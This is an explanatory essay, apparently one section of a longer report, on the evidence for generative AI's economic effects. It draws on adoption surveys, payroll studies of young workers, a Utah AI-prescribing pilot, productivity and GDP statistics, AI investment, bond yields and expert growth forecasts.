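AI companies know what their customers ask for, but their records leave out everyone who doesn't use AI. Researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each sorted large numbers of chats by the work task they seem to involve. Bick and colleagues compared the three companies' results with one another and with their own survey, and found that no two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4 (1 would be perfect agreement).

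Much of the trouble arises because the software sorting the chats usually has no information about the user's occupation. A lawyer who asks an AI to tighten a contract is drafting a legal document, but the chat looks like editing. More than 15% of OpenAI's chats ended up under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that officially includes this task. The logs are still useful for showing which basic activities people use AI for. Writing, for example, ranks first in both OpenAI's logs and the worker survey. The logs are a worse guide to which occupations use AI, but several studies of AI and jobs have used them for that purpose.

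### As fast as the personal computer

Generative AI has spread at work about as fast as the personal computer did, counting from each technology's first mass-market product. Bick, Blandin and Deming made this comparison in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, using surveys from 2024. When use at home is included, generative AI has spread faster than either the personal computer or the internet.

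Matching the computer's pace of adoption is less impressive than it sounds, because AI runs on devices that most workers already have. But the computer of 1984 improved much more slowly in its first few years at work than AI has.

Work use has risen steadily since then, by about two or three percentage points a quarter since the end of 2024. It has not accelerated as AI's abilities have over the same period. METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, but the share of workers using generative AI took nearly two years to rise from 33% to 45%. Hours of use have grown faster than the number of users, as one might expect, because a better model does more for someone who already uses AI. Even so, the share of hours that AI assists has grown by only a little under 30% a year.

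### How rules set the pace in Utah

In some kinds of work, regulation limits diffusion however good the AI is. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review, a trade publication, reported the company's claim that this was a first in the United States. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and the state relaxes its supervision in stages:

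1. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients.
2. Doctors review the AI's decisions afterwards, up to the 500th patient.
3. From then on, they check a weekly sample.

If the service saw 20 new patients a week (an invented figure), the first stage would take five weeks and the second another 20. It would therefore be nearly six months before the AI could prescribe with only spot checks, and a more capable model wouldn't shorten that. Extending the arrangement to other diseases or states would need further decisions.

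Still, the pilot counts a little against Andreessen's claim that the law prevents rapid change in health care. Utah tied each stage to a number of patients instead of a number of years, so a popular service could finish quickly. The state already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Using AI for paperwork is common in health care, though using it to prescribe requires a pilot. In early October, 27.6% of health and social care businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, three percentage points more than businesses in general.

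### Employment as a whole

Most firms say AI has not changed how many people they employ. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. The answers had been almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. But the survey counted firms, not jobs, and a manager who left a vacancy unfilled may well have answered "no change".

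For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had affected neither employment nor productivity at their firm over the past three years. Bick and Blandin also found that industries with higher AI use had not gained or lost more jobs than their earlier trends would predict.

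Martha Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab at Yale studied the occupational mix, meaning the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were replacing people on a large scale, the occupations most exposed to it should be shrinking relative to the rest. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that they found the mix broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change began before AI was widely used, according to beSpacific's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*. Gimbel and colleagues published these results in October 2025, so the data do not cover the AI agents of 2026.

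### The youngest workers

Stable totals can hide a large change in a small group. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from 2021 to June 2026. It divides occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of tasks that AI could do or speed up, using the same 2023 ratings as Acemoglu.

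Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The first version of the paper, in August 2025, became famous for reporting a 13% fall, but that estimate also adjusted for changes at each firm. On the simpler measure, the gap was 15% then, so it has grown by four points in less than a year.

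This finding is compatible with a stable occupational mix. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes at most about 0.6% of all jobs (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11), which is very hard to see in national totals.

Employers created the gap mainly by hiring fewer young people. Departures fell in both exposed and less exposed occupations. The decline among young workers is greatest in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them, and doesn't appear where they mostly use it to help with their own work. We would expect this if AI were replacing junior staff, but this evidence relies on the kind of chat classification that Bick and colleagues distrust.

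### Interest rates, over-hiring and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have been correcting for that. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table shows how much worse employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fared in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

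| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected office jobs. In their February 2026 reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that rates may have reduced hiring in general but did not explain the fall in entry-level hiring well.

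Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones, and it has since fallen by about 30. Over-hiring explains the first 13 points of the fall, which reversed that rise and were complete by the time ChatGPT appeared. The other 17 points came later. A correction for over-hiring should have stopped when employment returned to normal, but the fall continued for more than three years. The pattern also remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded.

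Education is the most serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the margin of error includes zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two possible reasons, which payroll data can't distinguish. One is that something else has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. The other is that AI is best at what universities teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect.

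A general hiring freeze could also hurt young people most, because they are looking for a first job. In *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described an American economy in which few firms were hiring or firing. Jobs with high AI exposure often require a degree, so a freeze would keep out more of their potential recruits at age 22. But the same divergence appears in jobs that do not require a degree, which counts against this explanation.

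The gap may also be larger at ADP's clients than in the country as a whole. A Census Bureau household survey, with data so far only to 2024, shows a gap of about 2 points between the most and least exposed fifths, while ADP's records show 13 points for the same period. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services. They differ most for education, health and government, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights survey answers. Separate government data give some support to the ADP result. Silicon Canals reports that a Census Bureau working paper found that early-career employment in the most exposed industries was 12% lower after ten quarters.

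In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of the new version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, as the original 13% did, have become more sensitive to technical choices. The simpler comparison is more robust but does less to rule out other causes.

### Denmark, where firms' use of AI is known

If AI is the reason for the missing jobs, firms that use it should be hiring fewer young people than firms that don't. Nobody can check this with ADP's American payroll data, which don't identify the firms. Humlum and Vestergaard could check it in Denmark for *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026). In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and journalists, and linked the answers to official records of pay, hours and employment.

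They found the same decline in early-career employment as in the United States. But employment among young people had changed no worse at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at workplaces that didn't. Using a chatbot also hadn't changed workers' pay or hours. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an average effect above 2% in either direction.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has two weaknesses. The records end in December 2024, when AI was mostly a chatbot that answered questions. And a comparison between firms can't detect anything that affects all of them equally. An accounting firm that doesn't use AI might still stop hiring trainees because it expects to need fewer soon, or because it is losing clients to rivals that use it.

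Other evidence points the other way. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared groups of American states by how much people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell most in the states with the heaviest use, by about 19%, though those states probably differ in other ways too. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) found that the age mix within Swedish employers shifted after generative AI arrived, although total demand for labour did not fall.

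### Why wages have not fallen

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Davis that found employment in sectors highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. If employers needed fewer people, one would expect pay to weaken as well.

Average wages can be misleading when firms stop hiring juniors. Suppose a firm has ten juniors earning $50,000 and ten seniors earning $100,000. Four juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them. The average salary rises from $75,000 to about $81,000, although nobody got a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer and at new recruits, and found only small differences in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. Firms also rarely cut pay, so a fall in demand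 for workers often affects hiring first. Steady wages are evidence against a collapse in demand, but are compatible with a modest fall.

### Change within jobs

AI may change what people do at work well before it changes how many people have jobs. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users who saved time spent it on other work tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces that encouraged AI had taken on entirely new tasks because of it, such as checking its output, compared with 8% elsewhere. The differences between employers were large:

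| | No encouragement, tools or training | All three |
|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot at work | about 40% | 93% |
| Use one daily | about 7% | 28% |

None of this would affect employment figures. Barr sees a similar pattern in the United States, citing a New York Fed survey in which many more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off. Some Danish users had also moved into better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful, but too few to raise average earnings.

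Like the dip in the J-curve, this hidden change fits both camps' views. Firms may be starting a long reorganisation, or they may be learning which tasks to hand over to AI and may need fewer people once it can do the rest of the job.

### What each camp can claim

The evidence so far favors the Washington Consensus. AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the personal computer did, most firms report no effect on employment, and only one small group of workers has clearly fared worse. Barr concluded in February 2026 that the research best fitted a gradual scenario. Data since then mostly fit that scenario too, although the gap for young workers has widened.

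That gap is the San Francisco Consensus's best evidence from the job market, because it has kept growing long after interest rates peaked and it appeared in the kind of work AI does best. But even if AI caused the whole gap, employers have hired fewer new workers without replacing their experienced staff with AI. The San Francisco forecast is also about AI far more capable than anything firms were using when these data were collected, so stable employment in June 2026 can't refute it.

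The forecast requires a break from current trends. If the share of working hours that AI assists kept growing at a little under 30% a year, it would reach half of all hours in about 2034. To reach half by mid-2030, it would have to grow by nearly 70% a year. Alternatively, agents could start doing whole jobs alone. That would appear first as falling employment among experienced workers, but ADP's payroll data showed no sign of this by June 2026.

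## Productivity statistics, investment and financial markets

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per hour should be growing much faster than usual. In the United States it has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the 2010s but close to the average since 1947. So far, AI has raised GDP growth mainly through companies' spending on data centres and chips. Long-term interest rates suggest that investors don't count on growth of 20% a year, but the rates can't show whether investors give it a small chance.

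### The latest figures

Real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, a pace that would produce 4.3% growth if it continued for a year. The annual rate was 2.2% in the second quarter and only 0.2% at the end of 2025, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), so one good quarter is a poor guide to the trend.

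Labour productivity fluctuates just as much. The figures below, for nonfarm businesses, come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.9% |

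Revisions can be large. The first estimates for the third quarter were 3.4% for GDP and 3.6% for productivity, and both rose by about a point within weeks. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. The output figures stayed the same, so measured output per hour went up. Together with a good fourth quarter, this raised productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. A recount of hours can change the trend by more than the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expected from AI.

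Total factor productivity (TFP) would be a better measure of what AI adds, because it leaves out growth from buying more equipment. But the Bureau calculates TFP only for whole years, so it has no figure for 2026 yet.

Output per hour at corporations outside finance rose by 5.0% in a year, according to the release. These corporations produce well over half of all business output, so productivity would have had to fall elsewhere to bring overall growth down to 2.4%. The Bureau may be measuring the two groups differently. In manufacturing, productivity fell by 0.1% over the year.

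### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to demand immediately, but the centre adds to supply only when people use it to produce more. Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* finds that AI has so far mostly added to demand. By early 2026, AI-related investment was adding about one percentage point to annual growth, slightly less than the same kinds of spending added at their peak in 1999.

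That figure covers all computer equipment, software and research, including research unrelated to AI, such as most drug company research. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a narrower estimate by the forecasting firm Pantheon Macroeconomics, which found that AI accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in the year to the end of 2025, or roughly 0.4 percentage points. Without AI, companies' spending on equipment would have fallen.

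Even these estimates may be too high if they leave out imports. GDP counts only what a country produces itself, so if a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $60 million of that goes on foreign chips, GDP rises by only $40 million. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, but a surge in imports of chips and other AI goods held growth back. Home building also shrank at a rate of 3.3%, as data centres displaced it.

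The timing of the recent pickup in US productivity growth makes it hard to credit generative AI. Output per hour started growing faster at the beginning of 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, when hardly any firm was using generative AI. It grew 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025, according to Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*. The investment boom came after 2024, so it can't have caused the pickup either. Productivity had also fallen in 2022, which makes growth since then look better than the longer trend.

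Nobody has directly measured AI's share of productivity growth, but the survey by Bick and colleagues gives a rough upper limit for AI used as an assistant. The time it saves workers has grown by about a third of a percentage point of working hours a year. If workers spent all of that time producing more, this use of AI would account for about a seventh of the 2.4% growth in productivity.

Prices can help show whether output is growing because of demand or supply. More demand tends to raise output and prices together, while more supply raises output and holds prices down. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year before, which looks like strong demand, although fuel had become much more expensive. But businesses' labour costs per unit of output rose by only 1.8% over the year and fell in the third quarter, which looks more like growing supply. Both demand and supply are probably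 growing.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet on whether this growth will last. Brynjolfsson, who helped develop the productivity J-curve, bet that output per hour in American business would grow by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. Gordon thought this unlikely because the average in the 2010s had been only 1.1%. Brynjolfsson expected AI to raise productivity in almost every industry, after a slow start while firms reorganised.

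Brynjolfsson is well ahead in the bet. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, which is close to the bet's starting point. For the average to reach 1.8%, productivity now has to grow by only about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029, which is slower than in the decade that made Gordon pessimistic.

In early 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* that the American economy was entering a "harvest phase", in which earlier investment in AI would begin to pay off. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* reports that Daniel Rock, one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors, thinks the AI now affecting the productivity figures is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to affect them. (Brynjolfsson, Rock and the post's author founded a company that helps firms adopt AI.) If Rock is right, AI took about a decade to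 affect national productivity, the sort of delay the Washington Consensus expects.

A win for Brynjolfsson would be weak evidence for the San Francisco Consensus, because the bet's threshold of 1.8% growth is below the average since 1947 and the bet doesn't require AI to be the cause.

### What GDP misses

GDP measures what people pay for. If someone asks a free chatbot a question instead of typing it into a free search engine, GDP hardly changes, even if the answer is much better. Statisticians also miss most of what firms invest in reorganising around AI.

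Better or cheaper services cause a different problem, because measured output depends on whether statisticians treat the new service as the same product as the old one. Suppose a lawyer charges $1,000 for a contract, and an AI service then writes an equally good one for $20. If statisticians treat the two contracts as the same product, they record a 98% fall in price and no change in real output. If they treat them as different products, real GDP loses $1,000 of legal work and gains $20 of software, even though the customer gets an equally good contract.

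GDP can also overstate the benefit of AI because it doesn't subtract the value that equipment loses as it wears out, and AI equipment wears out quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume that it loses a quarter of its value each year, compared with 7% for other capital. At that rate, a company with $100 billion of AI equipment must spend about $25 billion a year just to maintain what it has, and GDP includes whatever American suppliers produce of the replacements.

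The value that GDP leaves out could easily hide a few tenths of a point of growth, but not explosive growth. American GDP is about $31.5 trillion, so growth of 20% instead of 2% would add an extra $5.7 trillion in a year. For that to go unrecorded, the value of free AI services would have to rise by about $21,000 per American adult in that year.

### What AI companies' spending implies

Wachter and Wachter ask how productive AI must become to justify what companies are spending on it. They add up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Their figures for this spending as a share of American GDP are approximate because some of it is abroad.

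| Year | Spending ($ billion) | Relative to US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 755 | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | 1,090 | 3.4% |

Telecommunications companies' investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s, when they laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed at the time. The calculation for AI goes like this:

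1. If AI equipment loses a quarter of its value a year, spending of $155 billion in 2022 was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion.
2. If AI becomes *m* times as productive, companies will want *m* times as much equipment.
3. Buying that much in 2024 and replacing what wears out until the end of 2027 costs $620 billion × (1.75*m* − 0.75).
4. Companies are on course to spend $2,452 billion over those four years, which makes *m* about 2.7.

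The productivity of AI companies' capital would therefore have to rise 2.7-fold for the investment to avoid a loss. Those companies produced about 3% of GDP before the boom, so a 2.7-fold increase would add about 5% to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then consider scenarios in which one or two more booms of the same size follow in 2029 and 2030.

| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed probability | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average per year (points) |
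|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5% | 0.8 |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20% | 2.8 |
| "Singularity" | 2 | 25% | 58% | 8.3 |

The moderate scenario raises growth from the usual 2% to nearly 3% a year, which is compatible with the Washington Consensus. The middle scenario raises it to nearly 5%, which is too fast for the Washington Consensus and much too slow for the San Francisco Consensus. Even the scenario called a singularity averages only about 10%, though most of its growth comes after 2028, so growth in individual years could be considerably faster.

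In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that the probabilities come from treating each of the two years as a coin toss, rather than from an estimate, because nobody knows whether another boom will happen. The 2.7 figure is better supported, but it depends on companies investing sensibly, which Wachter says is an assumption. She compares the spending with the fibre-optic boom, which ruined investors although people eventually used the cables.

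Companies may also be overspending because each hopes to win the whole market. If every company invested as though it would be the only survivor, the required increase in productivity would range from 2.0-fold at Amazon to 6.1-fold at Oracle. But the calculation leaves out any benefit to firms that use AI, where economists usually expect most of the gains from a general-purpose technology. The spending is good evidence that executives at five companies expect a large market for AI, but they could be wrong about its size.

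### Why interest rates should rise

Bond markets reflect the views of many more people. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, show whether investors expect AI to transform the world. People who expect to be far richer in 2045 have little reason to save for 2045, and people who expect AI to have killed everyone by then have none. Either belief leads people to save less and borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. Economists express this with the Ramsey rule:

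*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth people expect in their consumption. *ρ* measures their impatience, including the risk that they won't be alive to spend their savings, and *θ* measures how quickly the value of extra spending falls as they get richer.

If *ρ* is 1%, *θ* is 1 and people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. If they are instead certain that growth will be 2% for ten years and then 20% for twenty, growth averages about 13% a year with continuous compounding, so the interest rate on a thirty-year loan should be about 14%. A 1% annual chance of extinction would instead raise *ρ*, adding about one point to the rate.

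Thirty-year inflation-protected American government bonds yielded 2.7% in May 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter, close to the 3% in the example with steady growth. In the online essay where they first made their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote that low long-term rates mean either that transformative AI is decades away or that markets are badly underestimating it.

A third possibility is that investors think explosive growth might happen but probably won't. The table applies the same example to this case.

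| Chance of 20% growth after ten years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 100% | about 14% |

A small chance of much faster growth barely changes the rate, because the bond keeps its full value in every future where growth stays normal. Wachter and Wachter reach a similar result with a more elaborate model. Even in their singularity scenario, the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, partly because uncertainty about the future gives people a reason to save. A yield of 2.7% is strong evidence that investors don't assume the San Francisco forecast is right, but the yield would be about the same whether they gave it a 10% chance or none.

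Some data support the link between growth and interest rates. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-protected bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, and inflation forecasts in 89 countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates. But expected growth in those economies was nowhere near 20%. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led not only to more of the old products but also to new ones, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

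Government borrowing makes it harder to tell whether AI is raising long-term interest rates. American government debt is about 120% of GDP, and lenders may want a higher return when a government borrows that much. Thirty-year real yields have risen by about three points since 2021, when they were below zero, but the Federal Reserve also raised interest rates sharply over that period. An increase of 0.3 points due to AI would be impossible to pick out.

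Traders who expect explosive growth have trouble correcting market prices. They could bet on rising interest rates, but they might lose money for years before the growth arrived. Those who expect extinction have even less reason to bet, because they couldn't spend the winnings.

### How bonds react to new models

One way to avoid the problem of debt is to look at how yields respond to news about AI. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Under the Ramsey rule, yields should rise if investors took each release as a sign of faster growth.

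Andrews and Farboodi found that long-term bond yields fell around the release of new AI models. The drop averaged more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The drop often began before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had already tried the model. It was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner than before.

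Under the Ramsey rule, lower yields mean that investors expect less growth or see less risk of an extreme outcome. With *θ* at 2, the average release would have lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. Thirty such reductions, if none reversed, would total 1.5 points, which is most of the economy's normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic while AI companies were doubling their spending.

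In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which draws on work with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, Wachter and Wachter question whether falling yields show lower hopes for growth. Other explanations fit better. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government can repay its debts more easily, and investors will accept a lower return on safer bonds. Wachter and Wachter calculate that two extra percentage points of growth would cut the government's debt thirty years from now by about 45% relative to GDP, which could lower yields by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. That would be enough to cancel most of the increase they expect from growth itself.

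The gains from AI could also go mainly to wealthy people who save most of their income, which would push yields down. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) may offer some support for this. According to Andrews and Farboodi, this follow-up study found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Open models might spread the gains more widely, among people who would spend more of them.

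Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously. Their results show convincingly that bond investors react to AI news, but a reaction of 0.1 points doesn't require a belief in transformation, because investors might react that much if they only expected somewhat better government finances.

### What share prices can show

Share prices are even more ambiguous, because a rising stock market could accompany several different beliefs about AI. Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth would raise companies' future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which make future profits worth less today. Fear that AI will cause human extinction would lower share prices.

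Wachter and Wachter nevertheless try to work out what investors expect. In May 2026, shares in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, paid annual dividends worth 1.06% of their price. If investors want the bond yield of 2.7% plus an assumed five percentage points for risk, they need a total return of about 8% a year, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year. If they wanted only three points for risk, the implied growth would be about 4.6%. Companies also return cash by buying back their own shares, and allowing for that would lower the implied growth further.

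Profits can also grow faster than the economy if companies keep a larger share of output. Workers received 52.7% of American business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. If that share kept falling, companies' payouts to shareholders could keep rising quickly for some years, even with GDP growing at 2%.

If investors value an AI developer at $2 trillion and want a return of 8% a year, the company could justify that price by eventually earning $160 billion a year, about 0.5% of American GDP. It could win those profits from other software companies without the economy growing any faster.

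## What experts forecast

Most experts expect AI to become much more capable by 2030, but they expect the American economy to grow by only about 2.5% a year. In a survey that ended in February 2026, economists gave a 14% chance that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. Even if that happened, the typical economist expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. AI experts forecast faster growth, but their median was also far below 20% a year.

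### Three scenarios for 2030

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, starting in October 2025. About half of the AI experts worked at AI companies and the rest researched AI policy. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The survey took eight hours on average, and respondents explained their forecasts in writing.

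Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030 and estimated how likely each was to be the closest match to reality.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive anywhere a person can | 47.4% |
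| Rapid | Outdo people at most mental and physical tasks; finish years of research in months or days | 14.0% |

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely firms used it, so respondents had to judge the speed of adoption themselves. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 12.6% chance, and the public gave it 18.1%.

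Claude Fable 5.2 had a 41.3% success rate on the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, so AI's ability to do freelance work seems to be improving faster than in the slow scenario.

### Modest growth, even with rapid progress

The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth, averaged over five years.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
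|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth is more optimistic than most. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine forecasts for 2025–2029 from government agencies, banks and others. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and the White House budget office's was 2.8%.

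The forecast for rapid progress is more surprising. In this scenario, AI would have been better than people at most work for nearly twenty years by the late 2040s, yet the typical economist expected growth then to be below the 4.06% average of 1951 to 1973. Under this forecast, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. By contrast, RAND's model, which is far from the most optimistic, projects growth of nearly 6% a year when AI can replace workers.

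Economists most often justified these forecasts by arguing that new technologies spread slowly, citing electricity, cars and computers. According to Karger and colleagues, economists also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. Others thought output would be lower if many people stopped working, but that argument is weak in a scenario where AI can do most of those people's work just as cheaply. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

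The forecasts behind the medians were also very uncertain. Assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%. The typical AI expert's range was 2.3% to 9.3%. Most respondents therefore considered 20% growth unlikely but did not rule it out.

Economists expected larger changes in work. They forecast that if AI progressed rapidly, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute a little over half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI. The richest tenth of households would own 80% of the country's wealth, as they last did in 1939.

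### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's effect on growth and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over how quickly firms will adopt it or how easily it can replace people. His table included the last two forecasts below. The first two, by other economists and Anthropic's researchers, fit the same pattern.

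| Forecast | AI it assumes | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Language models of 2023 | 0.07 points a year added to TFP growth |
| Anthropic | Claude models of 2025 | 1.0 to 1.2 points a year added to labour productivity growth |
| Korinek and Suh | AI that learns every task within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year |
| GATE | AI that eventually does every task | Growth reaches about 30% a year by 2035 |

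The forecasts are higher when they assume more capable AI. But a table like this can't separate the effect of that assumption from the effect of forecasters' views about economics, because people who expect more capable AI may also have different economic views. Karger and colleagues could separate the two because they asked everyone to forecast growth under the same scenario.

The researchers combined all the economists' forecasts and calculated how much of the total variance, a measure of spread, came from each of four sources. The results below are for growth in 2025–2029.

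| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in forecasts comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Economists' disagreements about growth at a given pace of AI progress matter roughly fifty times as much as their disagreements about the pace itself. The results for the late 2040s are similar, at 19.4% and 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong and that the dispute is mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy.

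This conclusion is too strong, partly because the 16.1% includes disagreements that have nothing to do with AI. About two-thirds of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where two economists could agree entirely about AI but differ about immigration or tariffs.

The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. That is a large disagreement about the pace of AI, but the calculation counts its effect on growth as disagreement about economics. A rough correction using the median forecasts would raise the share due to pace from 0.3% to about 2%, which is still small.

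The pace of AI progress has little effect on the growth forecasts of people who expect AI to raise growth only slightly. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 7% chance and another gives it 20%. If both think it would raise growth by 0.9 percentage points, their overall forecasts differ by only about 0.1 points. If both thought it would raise growth from 2.4% to 20%, their forecasts would differ by 2.3 points, about twenty times as much.

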